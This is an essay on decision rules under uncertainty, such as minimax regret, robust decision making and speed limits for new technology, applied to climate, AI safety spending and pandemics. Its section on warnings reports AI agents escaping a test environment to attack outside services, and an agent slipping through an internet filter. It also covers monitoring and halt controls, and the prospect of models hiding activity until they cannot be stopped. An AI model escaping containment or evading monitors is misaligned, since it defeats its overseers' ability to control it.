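Safety evaluations of AI models are uncertain evidence. METR, for example, was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a greater danger. A government using minimax regret would lower its estimate of the risk after reassuring results, but by less than if it fully trusted the tests.

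### Six climate models and seven discount rates

Climate policy offers the most detailed applications of the rule. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) compares six climate models, which predict between 1.57°C and 2.44°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. Climate scientists usually average such models, but nobody has a convincing way to weight them. For each model, the paper finds the path of emissions cuts that would minimise the combined cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. It then calculates how much more each path would cost than the best one if another model were right.

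The rule selects the path designed for FIO, the third least sensitive model. Manski and colleagues give the largest regret as 0.017, but this figure seems to come from the wrong cell of their table. It is the loss from following the path for MIROC, the most sensitive model, when FIO is right. In the fuller table in their next paper, which includes the same cases, the largest regret of the FIO path is 0.021% of discounted world output. A planner who prepared for the worst would follow the MIROC path and could lose 0.049%. The rule therefore still selects the FIO path and still has an advantage over worst-case planning, though a smaller one than the paper reports.

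*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) also covers disagreement about the discount rate, which determines how much a planner cares about harm far in the future. It combines the six models with seven rates from 1% to 7%, giving 42 possible states. It then compares 43 policies: the best one for each state, and no emissions cuts at all.

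In the central case, the rule selects the policy designed for a 2% rate and IPSL, the second most sensitive model. The table gives the largest regret for the policies designed for IPSL at each rate.

| Policy | Largest regret (% of discounted world output) |
|---|---|
| 1% rate | 0.505 |
| 2% rate | 0.273 |
| 3% rate | 0.919 |
| 4% rate | 1.812 |
| 5% rate | 2.854 |
| 6% rate | 3.975 |
| 7% rate | 5.128 |
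| No emissions cuts | 44.201 |

The chosen policy balances the risk of cutting emissions too little against the risk of cutting them too much. If the right rate is 1% and the climate is as sensitive as MIROC predicts, the policy cuts too little and loses 0.273%. If the right rate is 4% and the climate is only as sensitive as the lowest model prediction, it cuts too much and loses 0.270%.

The economists repeated the calculation for nine combinations of abatement cost and climate damage. The rule selected a 2% rate every time, with a largest regret between 0.172% and 0.478%. In seven of the nine, warming peaked below 2°C even under the most sensitive model.

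These results come from a very simple model. It starts from a high-emissions scenario and assumes that people can eventually remove carbon from the air on a huge scale, which DeCanio and colleagues call speculative. The planner can choose only policies that are best in some state, but a compromise that is not best in any state might have a lower maximum regret. The calculations also assume that one of the six models is right.

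In a March 2026 draft, *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski still considers minimax regret a reasonable way to set climate policy. It requires no subjective probabilities and avoids the extreme conservatism of a worst-case rule. But he lists further gaps in the earlier work, including unaddressed uncertainty about the costs of cutting emissions and the use of total world output to measure welfare, which ignores who gains and loses.

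Manski also criticises two American reports from 2025 to show what goes wrong when people compare policies without measuring costs and benefits. A National Academies report described the harm from warming without discussing the cost of preventing it. Manski credits a report for the Department of Energy with addressing how sensitive the climate would have to be for aggressive emissions cuts to be worth their cost, but suspects that it mixes science with advocacy. Calculating regret requires figures for both the harm and the cost. In arguments about AI, people who want more precaution seldom estimate what it would cost if the danger turned out to be small, and their opponents seldom estimate the loss if it turned out to be large.

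### Dividing an AI lab's computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret directly to AI, asking how a developer should divide its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works.

At full speed, the lab in the model uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already, is

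hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the hazard from operating models at the current capability level, k is the hazard from each step to a higher level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research adds to S, which reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator wants to minimise that probability within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% (about two months' worth) of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

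The regulator must commit to fixed shares of computing power without knowing which of 13 possible safety technologies is the true one. The technologies differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing computing power, whether the danger continues after the 18 months, and whether safety work also advances capability. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the chosen shares than under the best fixed shares for the true technology.

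Under what Gan calls full redeployment, customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end. The rule then keeps capability research at 50%, raises safety research to 14.5% and leaves customers with 35.5%. The table shows the results for six of the technologies.

| Safety technology | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe under the rule | Regret (percentage points) |
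|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Benefits from growing computing power | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 |
| Danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Also advances capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Benefits from computing power and advances capability | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |

In ten of the 13 technologies, safety work doesn't advance capability. The regulator loses at most 0.28 percentage points by not knowing which of these ten is real, across all the budgets and assumptions about redeployment that Gan tried. Each share costs customers the same in all ten, so the regulator knows in advance which shares are affordable. The ranking of those shares also hardly changes from one technology to another.

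In this model, the worst regret is 5.90 points, and it arises when safety work also advances capability. The finished AI then arrives sooner, which benefits customers, so a regulator who knew this could choose more safety research without exceeding the budget. A regulator who doesn't know has to stay within the budget in all 13 cases. A free test that revealed whether safety work advances capability would cut the worst regret to zero, while a test of whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90.

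A rule can have zero regret and still leave people in danger. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the rule leaves a 96.75% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is zero because no other fixed share on the list would do better.

The comparison with fixed shares also makes ignorance look less harmful. Gan tested shares in steps of half a percentage point. In the baseline technology, this rounding alone adds 0.37 points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the 0.28. A regulator who could schedule more safety research early in the period would reduce the probability to 51.01%, about seven points lower than under the fixed rule.

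Gan took the assumed 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. Gan also ran the model with known technology at starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the best customer-funded schedule roughly halved the danger each time. Changing the starting risk multiplies every hazard by the same factor, so a regret of 5.90 points would shrink to about 0.65 points if the starting risk were 10%. That is still worth 78 units in the shared example, almost four times the cost of the programme.

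Gan's regulator decides how to use a budget it is given. In the shared example, the decision is how large the budget should be, and the low regrets in the ten technologies don't establish that.

### Adding an option can change the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding or removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects.

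Suppose the government could speed up AI development instead of funding the programme. This would bring benefits worth 300 units but raise the probability of catastrophe by half. The table gives each option's result compared with doing nothing.

| Option | Result at 0.1% | Result at 1% | Result at 10% | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 220 | 294 |
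| Fund the programme | −17.6 | +4 | +220 | 17.6 | 311.6 |
| Speed up AI | +294 | +240 | −300 | – | 520 |

If the government can only fund the programme or do nothing, minimax regret favours funding the programme. Adding a plan to speed up AI changes the choice to doing nothing. The plan would have the best outcome if the danger is small, so including it increases the regret of the other two options in that case. The programme's maximum regret is then slightly higher than that of doing nothing.

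*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that maxmin expected utility never produces such reversals, because each option's score depends only on its own results. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that an option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. An adviser who controls the list of options could therefore steer the decision.

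Defenders have a partial answer. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding an option can't affect the choice if that option isn't strictly the best in any state. An adviser therefore can't make one option look more attractive by adding a clearly inferior one. Manski argues that the rule can still select an undominated option, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. He doesn't think Chernoff's objection is a good reason to dismiss the rule.

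The remedy is to list every serious option, including combinations. If the government could both speed up AI and fund the programme, the largest regret from doing both would be 180 units, and the rule would select that option. The example shows that a government can't apply the rule to a safety programme in isolation if it is also deciding how fast AI should develop. It is not an argument for speeding up AI, because the benefit of 300 units is invented.

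Minimax regret can also lead to inconsistent plans, though less severely than maxmin. In the earlier inspection example, a government using maxmin rejected the programme before the inspection and funded it afterwards, whatever the inspection found. Under minimax regret, a government facing a yes-or-no choice rejects the programme both times. If it can fund part of the programme, it funds none of it before the inspection and a sixth afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out axioms for a version of minimax regret that avoids such reversals.

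### The ends of the range decide

The 93% result depends only on the lowest and highest credible probabilities, not on the 1% estimate. In practice, the highest matters more. Replacing the low estimate of 0.1% with zero only lowers the fraction from 92.6% to 91.7%. The next table keeps the low estimate at 0.1% and varies the high one.

| Highest credible probability | Fraction funded | All-or-nothing choice |
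|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | Do not fund |
| 1% | 19% | Do not fund |
| 2% | 61% | Fund |
| 5% | 85% | Fund |
| 10% | 93% | Fund |
| 99.9% | 99% | Fund |

Most of the change comes when the highest probability in the range is low. The funded fraction rises from zero when that probability is 0.83%, the break-even point, to 61% when it is 2%. Many people who disagree about AI could agree that 10% is too high, but they would still have to settle whether the highest reasonable figure is 1% or 2%. If the range runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the 2022 AI experts' 3%, the government funds 83% of the programme.

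An extreme estimate does limited harm when the programme's size is fixed, because the government can't fund more than all of it, but it does more harm when the price isn't fixed. Under minimax regret, a government would pay at most the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible gains for an all-or-nothing programme. This is 121 units if the highest probability is 10%, but 1,200 units, or twelve years of GDP, if it is 99.9%. Maxmin would justify paying twice as much in each case.

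The climate results also depend on the low end of the range of discount rates. Removing the 1% rate from the table DeCanio and colleagues published makes the rule select a 3% rate instead of 2%, while removing the 7% rate changes nothing. Under the most sensitive model, making no emissions cuts loses 44.2% of discounted output at a 1% rate, but only 0.1% at a 7% rate. Mistakes cause large losses only if the future counts for a lot, so people who give it little weight have almost no influence on the choice.

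Dominitz and Manski accept that the choice can vary greatly with the set of states, and decision theory doesn't supply that set. A range can be so narrow that it implies unjustified confidence, or so wide that it ignores what is known. In their example, an American election poll from May 2024, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

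They recommend starting with the weakest assumptions and strengthening them step by step to show which assumption changes the answer. For the shared programme, this means asking forecasters to defend an upper limit. Evidence that could lower the limit from 2% to 1% would matter more than evidence that could lower it from 10% to 5%.

### Ignoring how likely each estimate is

Minimax regret gives the 10% estimate the same influence whether most experts support it or only a few do. A sceptic can fairly ask why a minority view should decide how the government spends $6 trillion.

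How much information about probabilities the rule ignores depends on what counts as a state. If the states were the final outcomes instead of the probability estimates, one of them would be a catastrophe that the programme would have prevented. Failing to fund it would have a regret of 11,980 units, compared with 20 for funding it needlessly. The government would therefore fund the programme at any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, which brings back Pascal's mugging. The shared example avoids this by treating each estimate as a state and calculating the expected result within it.

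*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) attaches a weight to each candidate probability. Suppose the government gives the two lower estimates a weight of 1 and the 10% estimate a weight of 0.1, then multiplies each regret by the weight of its estimate. The regret from not funding falls from 220 to 22, so the government funds 56% of the programme. In an all-or-nothing choice, it funds the programme if the weight on the 10% estimate is above 0.08.

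The weights answer the objection, but someone has to choose them, and minimax regret was attractive because it seemed to avoid that difficulty. Even the unweighted rule is not entirely neutral, because for a single all-or-nothing programme it gives the same answer as the expected value rule with half the weight on the lowest estimate and half on the highest. Anyone who thinks the 10% estimate deserves much less than half the weight has a reason to reject that split.

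DeCanio and colleagues offer a political defence of minimax regret that doesn't depend on probabilities. People who disagree about the facts, or about how much the future matters, may accept a policy that none of them considers a very large mistake. If the government funds 93% of the programme, believers in the 0.1% estimate and believers in the 10% estimate each think the policy is about 16 units worse than the best one. If it funds nothing, the first group is satisfied and the second thinks the policy is 220 units worse than the best one. This is a good argument for compromise between groups that both have reasonable grounds for their views, but it can't show that an estimate is reasonable. A group could shift the compromise in its favour just by stating a more extreme estimate.

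## Robust and adaptive plans

The decision rules so far each pick a plan and assume that the government will carry it out. Robust decision making treats a plan as a draft. Analysts look for the conditions in which it would fail, revise it and test it again. (Robust control, despite its name, is a different method.)

### Testing a plan until it fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making around the turn of the millennium. It has roughly five steps:

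1. List the options.
2. Build a computer model of their effects and give each uncertain input a plausible range.
3. Run every option through many combinations of inputs, called scenarios.
4. Find the conditions in which each option does badly.
5. Revise the options, run them again and compare those that remain.

David Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to ask whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in a simulated economy. They used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent a much larger number, then varied only the five inputs that mattered most. The tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technologies brought increasing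 returns to scale or people learned about them by adopting them.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only at the end, to show which beliefs would favour each policy. The combined policy was better if severe climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately probable. A minister could use that result without first choosing a probability for either.

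The last step can produce options that nobody listed at the start. In a flood-wall example in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, the first round of results may suggest a new arrangement of walls. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy". It reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, and people still have to choose among them.

### Mapping the shared programme

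The table shows the shared programme's net gain, in units, for twenty combinations of probability and effectiveness. The last column gives the effectiveness at which the programme breaks even, which is where probability times effectiveness equals 1/600.

| Probability | 2% effective | 10% effective | 20% effective | 40% effective | Break-even effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −19.8 | −18.8 | −17.6 | −15.2 | Impossible |
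| 0.5% | −18.8 | −14 | −8 | +4 | 33% |
| 1% | −17.6 | −8 | +4 | +28 | 17% |
| 3% | −12.8 | +16 | +52 | +124 | 5.6% |
| 10% | +4 | +100 | +220 | +460 | 1.7% |

The programme loses money in half the cells, but never more than its price of 20 units. Doing nothing is worse in the other half, where it can forgo hundreds of units. An analyst would look for a revised plan that loses less in the top left of the table and keeps most of the gains in the bottom right.

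One candidate is to fund the first year of the programme, for 2 units, and then review it. If the benefit is proportional to spending, the first year brings a tenth of the full programme's benefit.

| Conditions | Commit to ten years | Review after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.1%, effectiveness 20%, review correct | −17.6 | −1.8 |
| Probability 10%, programme useless, review correct | −20 | −2 |
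| Probability 10%, effectiveness 20%, review correct | +220 | +220 |
| Probability 10%, effectiveness 20%, review wrongly stops the programme | +220 | +22 |

The revised plan has a new weakness because its review could be wrong. Suppose the probability is 10%, the programme is equally likely to remove a fifth of the danger or none of it, and the review always recognises a useless programme. Committing to ten years then gains 100 units on average. The revised plan does better only if the review wrongly stops a working programme less than about 9% of the time. At a probability of 1%, the revised plan is better however often the review makes that mistake, because committing loses 8 units on average.

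Under this analysis, part of the dispute about the probability of catastrophe becomes a question of how well people can tell whether safety work is succeeding. That is also hard to answer, but researchers can at least study it, for instance by planting known flaws in a model and checking whether auditors find them.

### Good enough in how many futures?

When several plans remain, Lempert and colleagues usually recommend one that performs reasonably well in a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad, philosophers at Oxford, call this norm robust satisficing. ("Satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough.) In the version that keeps a set R of defensible probability estimates, it tells people to choose the option o with the highest value of

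μ(the estimates in R under which o has acceptable expected utility),

where μ measures how large a part of the set that is.

The norm differs from maxmin and minimax regret because the estimates in the middle of the range count too. But someone has to decide what is acceptable. A government could, for example, call an option acceptable if its expected loss is below some limit, then count how many of the three estimates in the shared example make the option acceptable.

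| Highest acceptable expected loss (units) | Doing nothing | Funding the programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Do nothing |
| 100 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Tie |
| 118 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Fund |
| 500 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Fund |

A limit of 1,000 units means tolerating about an 8% chance of extinction, which few people would call acceptable. With a stricter limit of 500, the norm doesn't rank either option above the other, even though the programme would gain 220 units if the highest estimate is right.

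Analysts who use robust decision making usually define "acceptable" as low regret. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit on how bad the outcome can be. With a limit on regret, adding an option can change which of the other options ranks best, the same defect Chernoff found in minimax regret. They also argue that a catastrophe is bad in itself, whatever else people could have done. For example, a runaway greenhouse effect that ended life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have stopped it. Gan's model of an AI lab supports their argument, since its rule had no regret in a world with a 97% chance of catastrophe.

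They also defend counting how often an option gives acceptable results rather than how often it ranks first. Martin Starr's "domain criterion" of 1966 selects the option that is best under the most probability estimates, much like an election in which each voter names one candidate. If 60% of voters favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination and each gets 30%, the tax wins with 40%. If voters can approve of several candidates, supporters of the combination can approve of both versions.

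A more basic objection is that using μ to measure the size of a set of futures looks very much like assigning probabilities to them, and people turn to this norm because they have no trustworthy probabilities. The choice of measure makes a large difference for the shared programme. Suppose its effectiveness ranges evenly from 0% to 40%, and the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 10%. If each percentage point of probability counts equally, the programme at least breaks even in 83% of cases. If each doubling counts equally, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, the figure is 48%. Anyone who reports that a plan "works in most scenarios" has chosen a measure, perhaps without noticing.

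Mogensen and Thorstad suggest one could reply that the set R might describe one properly vague opinion instead of a list of candidates, exactly one of which is correct. In that case μ isn't a probability measure. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they admit that it fails when the set consists of possible states of the world, since exactly one of those is real. Effectiveness is a fact about the world, so the reply doesn't work for the count in the shared example.

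No track record can settle the matter either, because the decisions for which people recommend the norm play out over many decades. The map of gains and losses is useful even without one, because the two sides can use it to see which combinations of probability and effectiveness they disagree about.

### Plans with trigger points

Flood engineers have written future revisions into their plans. These plans, called adaptive pathways, set out a sequence of measures and a signal for moving from each to the next. The planners estimate the conditions in which a measure will no longer be good enough and how long its replacement will take to build, then work backwards to set a deadline for deciding on the replacement.

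London's plan for the Thames estuary is a well-known example. A North Sea flood killed 307 people in England in 1953, but the Thames Barrier didn't come into operation until 1982. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, assumed about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but kept options open for up to 2.7 metres. Building for 2.7 metres immediately would probably have wasted a lot of money. The agency instead chose to maintain and raise the existing defences first, monitor ten indicators such as sea level and the condition of the walls, and review the plan regularly.

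After the first full review, the 2023 edition requires higher defences upstream of the barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than the original plan did. It also sets a 2040 deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the barrier, so that the work can be finished by 2070.

Even a simple trigger can be hard to interpret. Engineers want to close the barrier no more than about 50 times a year, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, but 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after heavy rain, so they were poor evidence about sea level.

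A flood in 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, which now plans flood protection for the whole country through its Delta Programme. The programme aims, by 2050, to limit the risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year for everyone living behind a dike. The strategies adopted in 2014 assumed that the sea would rise 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and officials reassess them every six years. The first reassessment, in 2020, kept the main strategies with some adjustments. In 2023, the Dutch weather institute raised its high-emissions projection to as much as 1.2 metres and could not rule out 2.5 metres.

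Some Dutch flood defences are easy to adjust. The government pumps roughly 12 million cubic metres of sand onto the coast in a typical year and can pump more if the sea rises faster. But a storm barrier can take decades to replace, so the government has to decide on a replacement while the evidence is still unclear.

Both plans depend on tide gauges, which have measured sea level for more than a century, and on the sea rising by only millimetres a year. AI risk has no measure that everyone accepts, and it may grow much faster.

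### The value of waiting

An adaptive plan puts off some decisions, which can be worth money. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as clearing an ancient forest. Someone who expects to learn more should count the loss of future choices against an irreversible act. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich, 2013) covers this work together with the models of prevention that began with Ehrlich and Becker.

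A government can't recover money it has spent on an AI safety programme, so it may gain by waiting until it knows whether the programme is necessary. But extinction caused by AI would also be irreversible, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

A two-period version of the shared example compares funding now with waiting. The government gives the three probabilities equal weight. It can pay 20 units for the programme now, or wait one period, learn which estimate is right and then decide. Funding now gains 68.8 units on average. If waiting does no harm, the government will later fund the programme only if the probability turns out to be 1% or 10%, for an average gain of (0 + 4 + 220)/3 = 74.7 units. Being able to decide later is therefore worth 5.9 units.

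But waiting does do harm if part of the danger falls in the first period. Let d be the share of the programme's benefit that the delay destroys. For small values of d, waiting gains

[0 + (24(1 − d) − 20) + (240(1 − d) − 20)] / 3 = 74.7 − 88d.

This falls to 68.8 when d is one fifteenth. If the danger is spread evenly over the next 75 years, the government can wait up to five years for the answer. If it all falls within the next 20 years, the limit is 16 months. Both limits are too long, because they assume that waiting will settle the probability completely.

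Waiting looks better to people who reject the 10% estimate. With equal weights on 0.1% and 1%, funding the programme now loses 6.8 units on average, but waiting gains 2 units if the delay does no harm. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as the delay destroys less than a sixth of the benefit. Someone with these beliefs should refuse the programme today but might well pay for research into whether it will be needed.

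The same logic applies to the release of a dangerous technology, where it favours caution. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 30 units in each of two periods, but has a 0.3% chance of a flaw that causes extinction after release. Releasing it now has an expected value of 60 − 0.003 × 12,000 = 24 units, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the developer first spends one period on testing that would reveal any flaw, the expected value is 0.997 × 30 = 29.9 units, so waiting is better even though it gives up half the benefits.

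On these numbers, this result holds only if the tests catch at least about 84% of such flaws. Otherwise, releasing the system now is still the better choice. Without tests, a delay would achieve nothing, since a later release would bring 30 units of benefit against the same expected loss of 36.

The prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution, even when harm accumulates. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed this in 2000, and Gollier and Treich developed the subject in a 2003 article on the precautionary principle. In the 2000 model, using a product builds up possible damage for later. People who expect better information have a reason to use less now, so that they keep room to respond to bad news. But they also expect to handle the danger better once they understand it, which is a reason to use more. If people have constant relative risk aversion and can adjust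 freely later, the first effect outweighs the second only when risk aversion is below 1, and many economists use higher values. The model fits pollution better than a single catastrophe, but it is a reason not to assume that expecting to know more later must support precaution today.

### Speed limits for a new technology

An AI system can be released gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how sectors of the economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. In the model, some sectors that adopt it may be unable to switch back. Harm looks less likely as time passes without trouble, so adoption should start slowly and usually speed up.

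Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of being harmful and, if it is harmful, a 20% chance each year of showing signs of it. After ten years without such signs, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 1.2%. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose.

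If AI keeps changing, years without a disaster are less reassuring, because ten safe years with weak systems are little evidence that strong ones are safe. Gans, the economist who doubted that anyone would sharply slow AI, raised a different objection in a 2025 article. He argued that if people discover harms mainly by using a technology, adopting it slowly also delays those discoveries. This favours faster adoption, especially when it is reversible.

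Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. It learns by scaling up, which it can't reverse, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The regulator knows no more than the company and possibly much less. The company also cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success.

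The regulator first works out what it would do if it ran the company itself with only its own information. It chooses a rising path of technology levels, ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ …, to maximise

E[the sum over t of β^(t − 1) × V(μₜ, ℓₜ)],

where V is society's expected payoff in a period, μₜ is the current belief that the technology is good, and β is a discount factor. It then forbids the company to exceed that path. Below the cap the company pays nothing, and the cap moves as the regulator learns more.

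Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the company might know and want. If the company has no private information, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company chooses to go more slowly, it has bad news or expects useful news. Since the company fears the harm less than society does, any reason good enough for it to delay is good enough for society too.

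If the number of technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only such policy that a regulator would never want to abandon halfway. This matters in practice because a company that expects the rules to weaken has a reason to delay complying. The result still holds if slower scaling also gives safety researchers time to make a bad technology good.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company's knowledge and motives, but it assumes that the regulator and the company start from the same probability that the technology is bad. This is an important limitation for a society that disagrees about the danger, because a regulator who starts at 0.1% may set a much looser limit than one who starts at 10%, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. The model also has only one company, which can't evade the cap, so it leaves out races between companies or countries.

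On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that would work like a moving cap, except that AI companies would have to agree on them among themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the companies to limit how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while building smarter AI.

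### Would a warning come in time?

A plan to slow or stop AI development needs a trigger, such as an incident, a test result showing a dangerous capability, or an alarm from software that monitors a model at work. OpenAI used all three in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. Preliminary tests also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company responded in part by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

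OpenAI also set a rule that its monitoring system should report worrying activity within 30 minutes. If the alarm suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the filter that blocks internet addresses and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's written safety case had assumed that the model could not get out. The company stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon's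 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the wider decision to about 25 September. The pause ended on 1 October.

This was a cheap and reversible precaution. If AI would add a percentage point to economic growth, delaying all its benefits by a year would cost 40 units, according to an earlier calculation. At that rate, an eleven-day pause by the whole industry would cost about 1.2 units, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A pause at one company should cost society far less. Nobody has measured how much this pause reduced the danger, but it gave engineers time to repair a fault they now knew was real.

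How useful a warning is depends on how long the response takes.

| Response | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Stop a model's output after a halt order (OpenAI's system in November 2026) | Up to 35 seconds |
| Raise an alarm and decide whether to pause | About an hour |
| Repair and retest a training system (September 2026) | Up to 11 days |
| Complete the shared prevention programme | 10 years |
| Plan and build the Thames Barrier | 29 years |

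The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published after the pause. A fast switch helps against an agent that misbehaves visibly, but it can't produce alignment research that nobody has done. Suppose the government waits for a trigger before starting the shared programme, and the trigger comes two years before the danger. At a probability of 10%, two years of work would gain 44 units after costs, compared with 220 for the full ten years. A government that takes the higher estimates seriously should therefore start the slow work before any trigger occurs, and reserve pauses and shutdowns for afterwards.

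Some dangers might come without warning. The September agent was caught after getting through a barrier that OpenAI believed was closed, and it did little harm. A more capable model might hide its activity or behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Triggers based on capability tests could act earlier than those based on incidents, but only if the tests work and the developer runs them before the dangerous stage of training.

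Somebody also has to act on the trigger. The Thames plan has published dates and a public agency responsible for them. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, and said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which outsiders can't check. Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems appear. In the same week, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. A company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost, so voluntary triggers are most likely to fail when a pause would have to be long.

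## Pandemic preparedness as a test of the rules

Governments have several times had to decide whether to pay for protection against a pandemic before anyone knew if one was coming. Because they later found out, these decisions are a useful test of the decision rules. A good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was good, so the fair test is to apply each rule to what officials knew at the time.

### Closing schools in 2020

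Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Itzhak Gilboa, Massimo Marinacci and Lars Peter Hansen, who had all helped develop rules for decisions under ambiguity, worked with public health researchers on how governments could use them. Their paper *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) separates three layers of uncertainty. The first is chance within a model whose probabilities are known. The second is disagreement across models, for example about how easily children infect one another. The third is the possibility that every model is wrong in a way nobody has noticed, which economists call misspecification.

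The expected value rule treats the first two layers alike, while the smooth model and maxmin are more averse to the second. Robust control can also deal with the third.

Berger and colleagues illustrate the second layer with a government deciding how long to close schools. If the virus spreads like influenza, largely among children, the best closure lasts 20 weeks. If it spreads like earlier coronaviruses, with little transmission between children, closing schools achieves nothing. In a third model, closures help at first and then less and less, and the best closure lasts 10 weeks.

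| Rule | Length of closure |
|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 10 weeks |
| Minimax regret | 10 weeks |
| Smooth model | 12 weeks |
| Maxmin, with the weights either equal or split between the first and third models | 13 weeks |
| Maxmin, with any single model possibly certain | 20 weeks |

The example leaves out minimax regret. The figure in the table assumes straight-line costs and benefits that reproduce the published 10 and 13 weeks.

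The 20-week answer depends on treating the influenza model as the worst case, a choice presumably made because the epidemic does the most harm in that model. If officials count only the net benefit of closing schools, the worst case is instead the model in which closure does nothing, and under maxmin the schools stay open. Maxmin had the same weakness in the shared example, where it rejected the programme once there was a chance that the programme was useless.

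A revised version of the work appeared in January 2021. In the UChicago News article *How embracing uncertainty can help policymakers during a pandemic*, Hansen said that decision theory helps officials describe the trade-off between best guesses and bad outcomes, and defend their choice, but doesn't make the trade-off for them.

### Splitting patients between treatments

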